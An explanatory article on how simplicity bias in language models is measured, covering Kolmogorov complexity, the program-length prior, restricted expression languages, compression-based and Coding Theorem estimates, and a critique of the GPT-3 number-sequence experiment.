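# Measuring simplicity bias in language models with restricted program and expression complexity

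## What does it mean for a language model to prefer simplicity?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning system to give simple outputs or rules more probability than complex ones, or to learn them more easily. It is one kind of inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner favour one generalisation over another when the data fit both. Researchers first studied it in classifiers and later in language models, the neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. Much of the interest comes from the long-standing question of why very large networks usually generalise when they could in principle memorise their training data and fail on everything else. A bias towards simple rules might help to explain this.

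Most people would call the sequence 0,1,0,1,0,1 simpler than 0,1,0,0,1,1, though each has three zeros and three ones. One way to test whether a language model prefers simplicity is to compare the probabilities it assigns to such sequences. Those probabilities are easy to obtain, but simplicity is harder to measure. A test over thousands of sequences needs a number for the complexity of each, and that number can't depend on the model or the experimenter's taste. The test must also rule out the possibility that the model assigns a higher probability to alternating zeros and ones because they were common in its training text.

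### The probability of a sequence

An autoregressive language model uses the preceding tokens in a text to assign a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn, so the sequence's log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

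Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the successive symbols of 0,1,0,1,0,1 the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Their product is about 0.097. The irregular sequence starts with the same three symbols, so its first three probabilities are the same. Its fourth symbol breaks the alternation and gets only 0.2. If the last two get 0.5 each, the product is 0.0075, so the model gives the alternating sequence about thirteen times the probability of the irregular one. A fair coin gives each sequence the same probability, 1/64. Gács (2021) begins *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* with a similar puzzle about why nobody believes a hundred heads in a row happened by chance, even though they are exactly as probable as any other sequence of a hundred tosses.

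Log-loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, measured in bits when the base is 2. In the example, the model's total log-loss is about 3.4 bits on the alternating sequence and 7.1 bits on the irregular one, compared with 6 bits on each for the coin. Longer sequences nearly always have a higher total, so a fair comparison requires sequences of the same length. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) scored number sequences in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* by adding up the log-probabilities of the digits alone, and they cut every sequence off at 30 digit tokens.

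*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a standard compression method can use a model's next-token probabilities to encode a text in about as many bits as the model's log-loss on it. If this code length were the measure of complexity, every model would favour simple sequences by definition. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes the more general point that any probability distribution amounts to a simplicity bias relative to the code that assigns the shortest codewords to its most likely outcomes. The claim that a model prefers simplicity therefore has content only if the measure of simplicity is chosen independently of the model.

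### Kolmogorov complexity

The standard independent measure is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops, written in a fixed universal programming language, meaning one that can express any computation. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand 1s in a row. A short loop prints them, and besides the loop, which has a fixed length, the program only has to contain the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. The first ten thousand binary digits of π look patternless, but their complexity is nearly as low because a program of fixed size can calculate them. The shortest program for a string with no regularity just contains the string itself.

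Most strings are of this last kind, as a count shows. There is one program of length 0, there are two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on, so fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs have length n − k or less. Each prints at most one string, and there are 2^n strings of n bits. If all of these are equally likely, then

P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1−k).

For k = 10 the bound is 2^(−9), or 1/512, so fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more, whatever its length. Among the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, at most 2,047 have a program of 10 bits or less. Short descriptions are scarce for rules too. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer.

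The count gives the measurements a baseline. An unbiased source almost never produces compressible strings, so a model that often produces them has some bias. There is also nothing to learn from an unbiased source. Goldblum and colleagues imagine a learner that sees a million 1s and has to guess the next symbol. If all continuations were equally probable, the next symbol would still have a 50% chance of being a 1.

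No program can compute K. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this by contradiction. Suppose some program could compute K for any string. Then a slightly longer program could take a number m, go through all strings in order, and print the first one whose complexity is at least m. That program needs a fixed number of bits, c, plus at most about 2 log m bits to hold m. For m equal to one million, this comes to roughly 40 bits plus c. Yet no program shorter than m bits can print a string whose complexity is at least m. When m is large enough, the program that prints the string is shorter than m bits, which is a contradiction, so the supposed program for K cannot exist.

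One can still approximate K from above by running more and more programs for longer and longer and keeping the shortest that has printed x so far. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but nobody can tell when, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x. Ordinary compression software gives a cruder upper bound. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, counting the decompression program; after they shuffled the data, the same method needed 836.7 megabytes. That is good evidence that the order of real text is far from random. Compression is little help with a six-symbol sequence, because the decompression program alone is far longer than the sequence. The theory also has trouble with very short strings, because K depends on the choice of programming language up to an additive constant, and for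 six symbols that constant can outweigh everything else.

### The program-length prior and Solomonoff induction

Kolmogorov complexity measures the simplicity of a single string. Using it to make predictions requires a probability distribution. The usual choice is the program-length prior, which gives a program of L bits a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) describes this prior as a machine that takes its program from coin tosses. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/1,024, and a particular 20-bit program with probability of about one in a million.

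Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is prediction with this prior. It starts with every program, weighted by length. As symbols arrive, it discards the programs whose output disagrees with them and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote of the rest. As an example with made-up lengths, suppose only two programs remain after 0,1,0,1,0,1: a 10-bit program that repeats "01" forever, and a 14-bit program that prints "01" three times and then only 1s. The shorter program has 16 times the weight of the longer one, so the prediction is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%. If the next symbol is 1, Solomonoff induction discards the shorter program and predicts with the longer one.

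The method also works on data that are partly random. Gács considers a sequence that alternates digits of π with digits drawn uniformly at random. As the data grow, the predicted probability approaches 1 for the correct digit of π and 1/10 for each possible digit in the random positions.

The coding theorem ties the two ideas together. Write m(x) for the total weight of all programs that print exactly x and stop. Then, in the form that *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives,

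c₁ · 2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ c₂ · 2^(−K(x)),

where the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the machine and not on x. (The theorem requires programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another.) A string with a short program is therefore a likely output of a random program, and the reverse holds as well. The theorem also supplies a rate. Up to a constant, the base-2 logarithm of the probability falls by one for each additional bit of complexity.

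No language model can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why, using an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that runs on a computer, there is a program that runs the predictor at each step and then outputs whichever of the two possible symbols the predictor did not rate as more likely. The predictor never learns the resulting sequence, even though the sequence follows a computable rule that Solomonoff induction would eventually learn. The question is therefore how closely a model approximates Solomonoff induction, and on which sequences.

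### Four claims under one name

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the literature on simplicity bias uses "several inequivalent notions of simplicity". It separates the simplicity of random networks and of finished predictors from the order in which a network learns. For language models, it helps to distinguish four claims.

One meaning is that **the model gives simpler outputs higher probability** when its weights are fixed. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses the term this way, for a preference for simple functions "even before training". *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes common ways of setting up a network as inducing a distribution over functions that is sharply skewed towards simple ones. An experimenter can test a language model for this preference by collecting sequences of equal length and known complexity,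 then checking whether the model gives the more complex ones lower probability. Running the test before and after training separates the architecture's contribution from the data's.

**Simple rules are learned sooner.** This preference is measured by training time or the number of training examples. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews work in which networks first learn differences between class averages, then correlations between pairs of features, and then more complex statistics. Networks also fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying parts, which is called spectral bias. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) treats this as a "related but different effect" because it concerns training dynamics. *Position* also raises the possibility that the real bias is towards patterns that occur often in the training data, and that simple patterns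 may just happen to be common. This concern applies fully to language, so an experiment on learning speed has to train models on tasks of known complexity while controlling how often each pattern appears.

**A learner with a simplicity bias chooses the simpler of two rules that fit the data.** *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) defines the term this way and adds that the complex rule may be more robust. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a function that maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range. The data show that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule f(x) = x gives 0 for an input of 0. The rule f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taking the remainder after division by 19, fits the three observations equally well but gives 9. In all, 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data, and they are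 spread evenly over the 19 possible answers for that input. The data don't favour 0, so if a learner answers 0, the preference comes from the learner. Testing for this bias requires data that two rules of different complexity both fit, and a further input on which they disagree.

**Predictions match a program-length prior.** This is the most demanding of the four, because it specifies how much simplicity should count. A model whose probabilities halve with every three bits of added complexity favours simple outputs, but at a third of the rate the coding theorem gives. A model that always chooses the simplest rule also fails to match the prior. In the example with two programs, it would predict 0 with certainty, while Solomonoff induction leaves about 6% for the alternative. A proper test computes the weighted average over programs and compares each resulting probability with the model's.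 Ebtekar and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea, find "some indications" that modern models have a bias of this kind, and consider it an open question whether the known biases of networks extend to all short programs.

Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. A network might learn a simple rule early in training and later replace it with a complicated one that fits better, so we can't infer much about the finished model from the order in which it learned. An untrained model might produce repetitive strings and still be slow to learn a short program that involves no repetition. Solomonoff induction has no training phase, so even a model that matched it perfectly could have learned quickly or slowly.

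### Why a restricted language makes the question testable

All four experiments need sequences or rules whose complexity the experimenter knows. K cannot be computed, so the experiments use a restricted language instead of a universal one. A restricted language is a small formal language of programs, expressions or formulas whose members a computer can list up to a size limit. The restricted complexity of an object is the length of its shortest description in that language.

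Goldblum and colleagues used arithmetic formulas built from the number 2, the position i in the sequence, and the operations of addition, multiplication and integer division. For instance, the formula (2 + i) × i generates 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. K is uncomputable because a shorter program might still be running, but these formulas contain no open-ended loops, so every one of them finishes. Only finitely many exist below any given size, so searching them all from the smallest up is certain to find the shortest formula for a sequence, if one exists within the size limit.

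For binary sequences, the same researchers chose an even simpler language, whose only operation is to repeat a block until the output is long enough. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest block that generates it. The sequence 0,1,0,1,0,1 has complexity 2, because repeating the block 0,1 generates it. No block shorter than the full six symbols generates 0,1,0,0,1,1, so its complexity is 6.

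## How is complexity calculated in a restricted language?

*Learnability of Autoregressive Transformers* (Hong, 2025) gives an algorithm for finding the shortest expression. It has six steps when applied to the arithmetic language of Goldblum and colleagues.

1. Choose the primitives, the basic parts of every expression. Here they are the number 2, the position i (counted from 0), and the operators +, × and //. The sign // stands for integer division, which drops the remainder, so 7 // 2 is 3.
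2. Assign a cost to each primitive. In the simplest scheme an operator costs 1 and everything else is free.
3. List all expressions in order of total cost.
4. Run every expression on the same inputs, in this case the positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.
5. Group the expressions that give the same output on every input.
6. Keep the cheapest expression in each group. Its cost is the restricted complexity of the sequence that the group produces.

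It helps to draw each expression as a tree, with a 2 or an i at every leaf and an operator wherever two branches meet. Two trees have no operator at all: 2 and i. There are 12 trees with one operator, because each of the three operators takes one of two leaves on either side. Two of the 12, 2 // i and i // i, divide by zero at i = 0, so the search drops them. The other ten yield only six different sequences:

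| Sequence | First terms | Trees that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2 + 2, 2 × 2 |
| i + 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 + i, i + 2 |
| 2i | 0, 2, 4, 6 | i + i, 2 × i, i × 2 |
| i² | 0, 1, 4, 9 | i × i |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 // 2 |
| floor(i/2) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | i // 2 |

No tree without an operator produces any of these, so all six have complexity 1. There are 144 trees with two operators. Four of them, including (2 + i) × i, produce the sequence 0, 3, 8, 15. No smaller tree does, so that sequence has complexity 2. Many of the 144 trees produce no new sequence. For example, (2 × i) // 2 equals i, which needs no operators.

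Some of the rankings are odd. The constant 3 needs two operators, as in 2 + (2 // 2), while 4 needs one. This makes the sequence 3, 3, 3 more complex than 4, 4, 4, only because the language has 2 as a leaf but not 1.

The range of inputs also matters. Both (2 // 2) // 2 and i // (2 + 2) give 0 at the first four positions and first differ at the fifth. An experiment on four-term sequences should group them together, since they produce the same sequence, but an experiment on rules needs enough inputs to tell them apart.

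The number of trees grows quickly with the number of operators. There are 2 trees with no operators, 12 with one, 144 with two, 2,160 with three, 36,288 with four, and about 240 million with seven. Goldblum and colleagues listed small trees with a depth of at most 7, where depth is the number of operators on the longest path from the top of the tree to a leaf. Limiting depth alone would not have been enough, because more than three trillion trees have a depth of 4 or less. A search for shortest expressions can save work by building larger trees only from the expressions it has kept. If it has kept one-operator expressions for six sequences, it has to try 72 two-operator trees instead of 144.

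### From size to bits

Counting operators is enough to rank sequences, but a comparison with a program-length prior requires a length in bits, and therefore a code for the trees. One option is prefix notation, which puts each operator before its two arguments and needs no brackets, so (2 + i) × i becomes × + 2 i i. If all five symbols of the language are equally likely, each takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, and the whole expression takes about 11.6 bits. Each extra operator also requires an extra leaf, so it adds about 4.6 bits and divides the expression's weight by 25.

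Someone reading prefix notation from left to right always knows where the expression ends. At the start there is one empty place to fill. An operator fills one place and opens two more, and a leaf fills one. In × + 2 i i, the number of empty places goes from 1 to 2, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0, which marks the end. It follows that no complete expression is the beginning of another. For any binary code with this property, the Kraft inequality holds:

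Σ 2^(−length) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all codewords. (The same bound applies to the five-symbol code here, with length equal to the number of symbols times log₂ 5.) The reason is that 2^(−length) is the probability of producing a given codeword by random choices. Since no codeword begins another, one run of random choices can complete at most one of them first, and the probabilities of such exclusive events can't add up to more than 1.

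In the arithmetic language the sum has an exact value. Let Z be the probability that random symbols eventually form a complete expression. The first symbol is a leaf with probability 2/5, and then the expression is complete. With probability 3/5 it is an operator, and then two more expressions must follow, each of which is completed with probability Z. So

Z = 2/5 + (3/5)Z².

The two roots are 2/3 and 1, and the total weight of all trees is 2/3. Trees of depth 0 have a total weight of 0.4. Including depth 1 raises this to 0.496, and including depth 2 raises it to about 0.548. Each total comes from putting the previous one into the right-hand side of the equation, and a number below 2/3 always gives another number below 2/3, so the totals approach 2/3 rather than 1. The remaining 1/3 is the probability that the symbols never form a complete expression. This can happen because operators are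 more common than leaves in this code, so empty places can be added faster than leaves fill them.

The Kraft inequality limits how many expressions can have short codes, so shortening some codes may require lengthening others to stay within the total. A different code can also use the total more fully. For example, one bit could mark whether the next symbol is a leaf or an operator, with one more bit to identify a leaf or log₂ 3 more bits to identify an operator. Then Z = 1/2 + (1/2)Z², whose only root is 1, and (2 + i) × i takes about 11.2 bits instead of 11.6.

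### Shortest length and summed weight

The sequence 2i and the constant 1 both have a shortest length of three symbols, or 7.0 bits, in the five-symbol code. But three one-operator trees produce 2i and only one produces the constant 1. Each tree has weight 1/125, so the total weight is 3/125 for 2i and 1/125 for the constant. Counting only these trees, those weights convert to 5.4 bits for 2i and 7.0 bits for the constant. The shortest length doesn't reflect the fact that random expressions of this size produce 2i three times as often as the constant.

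For a universal language, the coding theorem guarantees that shortest length and summed weight agree to within a constant. Its proof requires a language that can run any decoding program, so the theorem doesn't carry over to arithmetic trees. The right measure depends on the claim under test. Shortest length is reasonable for testing whether a model favours simple sequences, and Goldblum and colleagues used it to test GPT-3. Solomonoff induction averages over all programs, so comparing a model with it requires the summed weight. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) therefore adds up the weights of all programs with the same behaviour on a small machine called F. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) also compares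 models with a whole class of 177,591 programs.

Summed weight is harder to determine than shortest length. A search in order of size can stop once it finds a shortest expression, but every larger expression with the same output still adds to the sum. Trees with up to two operators hold about 81% of the total weight of 2/3, so a search that stops there leaves out almost a fifth. The sum also depends on how many ways the language offers to write the same thing. If an experimenter treats 2 × i and i × 2 as one expression, the total for 2i falls to 2/125, or 6.0 bits, but its shortest length stays the same.

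### What the main languages can express

The language of repeated blocks is small enough to list completely, and Goldblum and colleagues applied it to all 1,024 binary strings of length 10. Only 22 of these strings can be generated by repeating a block of four symbols or fewer, and 284 need a block of all ten. Most people would call nine zeros followed by a one simple, but it is among the 284 because the language can only use repetition, and no shorter block generates that string.

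*LT²C²* (Romano, Sigman and Figueira, 2013) uses a slightly richer language to look for patterns in binary strings that people produced while trying to be random. Its programs print single bits or repeat a smaller program a chosen number of times. With one choice of instruction sizes, a program that prints 1001001001 bit by bit has size 10, while one that repeats 100 three times and then prints a 1 has size 4.5. The smallest program in the paper's example, with size 3.8, prints a 1 and then repeats 001 three times, producing each 00 by repeating 0 twice. A string's complexity depends only on the complexities of the shorter strings inside it, so a computer can calculate it in a reasonable time by working up from short pieces to long ones, without an exhaustive search.

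Other languages describe rules instead of sequences. A Boolean formula combines true-or-false features with "and", "or" and "not". Hong reports that the psychologist Jacob Feldman measured a rule's complexity by the length of its shortest formula, counting each appearance of a feature. "a and b, or a and not b" reduces to a, which has complexity 1. "a and b, or not a and not b" can't be shortened, so its complexity is 4. Boolean formulas can be grouped exactly by the rule they express, since three features, for example, allow only eight combinations of inputs and hence 2⁸ = 256 rules. Numerical formulas work similarly, with tests such as "greater than 5" in place of the features.

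RASP-L is a small programming language for functions that turn one list into another. Its operations mirror what a decoder-only transformer, the network design behind most language models, can compute. To prepare for an experiment on how easily transformers learn these functions, Hong ran RASP-L expressions with up to three nested function calls on binary lists of up to five symbols. Hong grouped expressions that gave the same outputs, so adding zero to every element counts as the same function as leaving the list unchanged, and found 1,382 distinct functions.

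The complexity of a RASP-L expression depends on what counts as one call. The operation kqv, which imitates how a transformer uses information from earlier symbols, contains several simpler operations. When Hong replaced kqv with those operations, the maximum depth rose from 3 to 7. Hong did this only after choosing the shortest expression in each group, so another expression in the group might be shorter after the replacement.

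Turing-complete languages, which can express any computation, make step 4 of the procedure harder because some programs never stop, so the experimenter has to set a time limit. The usual example is the Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of instructions. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) covered all two-symbol machines with five internal states, about 26.6 trillion of them. Even though symmetries made it unnecessary to run every machine, the calculation took 18 days on 25 processors.

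A four-state machine that is still running after 107 steps will never stop. Nobody knew the corresponding limit for five states in 2012, so Soler-Toscano and colleagues used a limit of 500 steps. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) have since proved, in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, that the true limit is 47,176,870. Using 500 instead probably makes little difference to the measurements. When Soler-Toscano and colleagues ran a sample of 12.3 billion machines for up to 5,000 steps, only 50 stopped after step 500.

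| Language | What it can express | What counts towards the cost | How far a search can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic trees | Number sequences with a formula in the position i | Operators or symbols | About 253 million trees with up to seven operators |
| Repeated blocks | Any binary string, but only plain repetition shortens it | Length of the block | All 1,024 strings of length 10 |
| Print and repeat | Any binary string, with nested repetition | Printed bits and repeats | Direct calculation, with no list of programs |
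| Boolean formulas | True-or-false rules about a few features | Appearances of features | All 256 rules for three features, 65,536 for four |
| Numerical formulas | True-or-false rules about a number | Tests and the words that join them | 1,024 possible rules for the numbers 0 to 9 |
| RASP-L | Functions from lists to lists | Nested function calls | 1,382 distinct functions with up to three nested calls |
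| Small Turing-complete machines | Any computation that fits the limits on size and time | Instructions or internal states | 86 million valid programs on machine F, up to 13 instructions |

### An upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity

Restricted complexity, measured in bits, limits Kolmogorov complexity from above. If R(x) is the length of the shortest description of x in a restricted language, then

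K(x) ≤ R(x) + c,

where c depends on the restricted language and not on x. To see why, write an interpreter for the restricted language in the universal one. The interpreter followed by the shortest restricted description is a program that prints x. It may not be the shortest such program, but the shortest can't be longer. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, together with the instruction to stop after the required number of terms if all the sequences have the same length.

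This constant makes the bound nearly uninformative for short sequences. Suppose the interpreter for arithmetic trees takes 2,000 bits. The bound for 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on is then about 2,012 bits, but writing out a sequence of 30 decimal digits takes only about 100 bits. The bound becomes informative for a million terms of the same sequence, where 2,012 bits plus a small amount for the length replace millions of digits. For sequences as short as those in most experiments, the restricted complexity measures how briefly the chosen language can describe the sequence, and the inequality adds very little.

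The bound is also one-sided, so a long restricted description may just mean that the language lacks the right operation. The alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 needs only a two-symbol block in the language of repeated blocks. The arithmetic language has no direct way to express alternation, but a formula with five operators produces it: (2 × (i // 2) + 2) // (i + 2). If a model gives high probability to a sequence that scores as complex, the mismatch may therefore come from the measure rather than the model.

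### Compression programs

Compression programs such as gzip need no special language, and they give an upper bound on K that can be informative for large files. The bound is useless for short strings, even if we ignore the decompressor's length, because gzip adds 18 bytes (144 bits) of header and trailer to the compressed data.

Researchers often avoid this overhead by counting the pieces a compressor would split a string into, instead of measuring the size of the compressed file. Lempel–Ziv methods, the family behind gzip, read a string from left to right and cut it into phrases, each the shortest stretch that has not appeared earlier in the string. In *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024) count the phrases in the string and in its reversal, average the two counts, and multiply the result by log₂ n, where n is the length of the string.

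The string 010101 splits into 0, 1 and 0101, which makes three phrases, and its reversal also has three. The irregular string 010011 has four in each direction. The formula gives 7.8 bits for the alternating string and 10.3 bits for the irregular one. It correctly ranks the irregular string as more complex, but both values exceed the six bits needed to write out either string. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge that this happens often with short strings, and they rescale the values to fit the expected range.

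A more basic limitation is that these methods detect little besides repetition. Romano and colleagues give the example of the binary numbers written one after another (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). In the long run every block of a given length appears equally often, as it would in random data, yet a short program prints the whole string. In *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, Zenil (2020) argues for this reason that Lempel–Ziv compression measures statistical redundancy and should not be treated as a measure of Kolmogorov complexity. In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) defends using compressors on natural data, assuming that such data contain few hidden mathematical patterns like the digits of π.

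That assumption is plausible for ordinary text but fails for sequences in an arithmetic language, where the pattern is a formula by design. The terms 0, 3, 8, 15, 24 and 35 never repeat, so a compressor can't shorten the sequence much, even when it is long.

### The Coding Theorem Method

The Coding Theorem Method estimates the complexity of short strings from how often small machines produce them. Soler-Toscano and colleagues took the number of five-state machines that print a string s and divided it by the number that stop at all. Calling this fraction D(s), the estimate is

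CTM(s) = −log₂ D(s).

This is a summed-weight measure in which all machines have equal weight because they have the same number of states. It uses the coding theorem to convert frequency into complexity.

The method gave values for 99,608 strings, including every string of fewer than 12 bits. It distinguishes between short strings that a compressor treats alike, sorting the 128 strings of seven bits into 31 levels. Constant strings are the simplest, followed by strings such as 1111110 and then by alternating strings. The method sometimes orders strings differently from the simpler language of repeated blocks. Small machines print 10111101 (1011 followed by its mirror image) slightly more often than 10111011 (1011 repeated), so the method estimates their complexities at 20.8 and 21.0 bits. In the language of repeated blocks, the first string is more complex than the second, with complexities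 of 5 and 4.

Vitányi objects that the coding theorem holds only up to a constant, and that the method ignores this constant. None of the five-state estimates is above 30 bits, but Vitányi puts the constant at much more than 100, so the result is "only suggestive" as a measure of Kolmogorov complexity. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014), which supports the method, accepts that the theory gives no reason to expect it to rank short strings correctly, and points instead to agreement between the results from quite different kinds of machine.

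Soler-Toscano and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.93 between the results for four-state and five-state machines. This is weaker evidence because both sets of machines follow the same design. Vitányi's objection seems right about Kolmogorov complexity, but it is much weaker if the estimate only describes how often five-state machines print a string, because that frequency is exact apart from the effect of the time limit.

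### The Block Decomposition Method

The Coding Theorem Method soon becomes too expensive as strings get longer. *An Algorithmic Information Calculus for Causal Discovery and Reprogramming Systems* (2017) puts its reach at about 12 symbols. The Block Decomposition Method, which Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016) describe in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, extends it by cutting a long string into short blocks. If block xᵢ appears mᵢ times, the estimate is

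BDM(X) = Σ (CTM(xᵢ) + log₂ mᵢ),

with one term for each distinct block. Sixteen copies of 10111011 in a row, for instance, cost 21.0 bits for the block and 4 bits for the number of copies.

The formula ignores the order of the blocks. For example, a string of 8,000 bits could consist of 500 copies of 10111011 and 500 copies of 10111101. Its estimate is about 60 bits whether the blocks alternate or come in a random order, although specifying a random order takes about 995 bits. The method can therefore greatly underestimate a string's complexity, which a compressor never does if the length of the decompressor is included.

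It can also err in the opposite direction, by overestimating complexity. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method counts the full complexity of two different blocks even if a short program turns one into the other. A block and its complement, with every 0 and 1 swapped, add as much to the total as two unrelated blocks of the same complexity. The proposed revision, BDM 2.0, would describe some blocks in terms of others. Finding the combination that gives the shortest description is NP-hard, which in practice rules out exact answers for large objects. The proposal does not yet have a finished implementation.

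## Do trained models give simple number sequences higher probability?

In the most direct test on trained language models, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) compared the complexity of number sequences with the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to them. They tested several versions of GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2020, from the small Ada to Davinci, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts during training).

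### The GPT-3 experiment

The sequences and their complexities came from the arithmetic language of expression trees. The researchers wrote each sequence as text, with a special marker at the start, commas between the terms, and a separate token for each digit. For example, the terms 10 and 11 became the five tokens "1", "0", ",", "1" and "1". By default, GPT-3's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits numbers unevenly. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 42235630, which becomes 422, 35 and 630.

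A sequence's score was the total log-probability of its first 30 digits, without the commas. The researchers averaged the scores of all sequences with the same complexity and plotted the averages.

The average log-probability fell roughly linearly as complexity rose, so the probability fell roughly exponentially. This pattern was stronger in the larger models, and Davinci gave the simple sequences higher probability than Ada did. A second plot showed the total log-probability as digits were added. The total dropped by smaller amounts as the sequence went on, especially in the larger models, which means the models gave later digits higher probability. This second result is only weak evidence of a simplicity bias, because any predictor that learns from earlier digits will give higher probability to later digits in a regular sequence.

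Goldblum and colleagues call the fall with complexity "not far from the Solomonoff prior". A straight line of any downward slope is an exponential fall, but matching the prior requires a particular slope. In the five-symbol code for arithmetic trees, the log-probability would have to drop by 3.2 nats for each extra operator. (A nat is the unit of log-probability for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

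The effect of model size is also hard to interpret, because the slope of a model's line depends on both its preference for simplicity and its ability to work out the sequences. Suppose that Ada and Davinci can only guess on the most complex sequences, and that Davinci is better at the arithmetic behind the simple ones. Davinci's line would then be steeper even if the two models had the same preference for simplicity. A better model that could also work out the complex formulas might have a flatter line than Davinci.

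### Would any predictor show the same fall?

One objection is that the exponential fall is a mathematical necessity. A commenter in *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, an online forum discussion, points out that the number of programs grows exponentially with length, so any probability distribution over them must fall at least exponentially. The same reasoning seems to apply to number sequences. If N(k) sequences have complexity k, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so

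mean probability at complexity k ≤ 1/N(k).

N(k) grows rapidly with k, so this ceiling comes down rapidly.

However, a predictor's probabilities can stay under the ceiling without falling as complexity rises. For example, a predictor that gives each digit a probability of 1/10, whatever came before, gives every 30-digit sequence a probability of 10^(−30). That is a log-probability of about −69 nats, so the plot is a flat line. There are about 240 million trees with seven operators, so even at that complexity the ceiling is no lower than −19 nats, about 50 nats above the flat line.

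A predictor designed for sequences from trees with at most seven operators could also produce a flat line, by giving every possible sequence the same probability. There are fewer than 253 million such sequences, so the line would be flat at −19 nats or higher. The commenter's argument rules out a flat line over infinitely many programs, but not one over the range of an experiment. The fall in GPT-3's line is therefore informative, because the line could have been flat.

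The ceiling is higher than the one the formula gives, because the scores leave out the commas. The sequence 1, 1 and the single number 11 contain the same digits, and each score takes the comma positions as given. The probabilities therefore add up to at most 1 for each arrangement of commas, but their total over all arrangements can exceed 1.

The opening post of the same forum discussion notes that a short program has a huge number of longer versions that do the same thing, because one can add code that never runs. Arithmetic trees can be padded in a similar way. For example, i × (2 // 2) is just i with two wasted operators. A predictor that picked at random among all trees with up to seven operators, with no penalty for length, would still produce simple sequences far more often than complex ones, because a short formula leaves more room for padding. So even if GPT-3 does favour simple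 sequences for their own sake, the curve can't show whether it penalises long formulas or just has more ways to arrive at simple sequences.

### The size of the numbers

Although every input had 30 digits, some sequences fit many more terms into that space than others.

| Sequence | Operators in the formula | Complete terms in 30 digits |
|---|---|---|
| i | 0 | 20 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 30 |
| i² | 1 | 14 |
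| i⁴ | 3 | 10 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 30 |
| i⁸ | 7 | 7 |

The sequence i⁴ gives a model only ten complete values to infer the rule from, and 24 of the 30 digits belong to numbers with three or more digits. Predicting those digits takes multiplication. Counting from 0 to 19 is much easier because, from 11 onwards, each number has the same first digit as the one before.

An invented predictor shows how much this could matter. When the previous number has at least two digits, the predictor assigns probability 0.9 to the next number starting with the same digit and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine digits. In all other cases, it assigns each digit probability 1/10. Its log-probability is about −49 nats for i and −87 nats for i⁴, compared with −69 for uniform guessing. It favours the simpler sequence by 37 nats, even though it doesn't use formulas.

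In the arithmetic language, longer formulas allow faster growth, so number size tends to rise with complexity. Number size is therefore a confound, because it could produce the same result as complexity. Gruver and colleagues have some evidence that the difficulty of the arithmetic matters separately from the length of the rule. When they asked GPT-3 to continue various artificial series, it had more trouble with exponential growth than with most other patterns, even though the rule for exponential growth is very short (multiply the last value by a constant).

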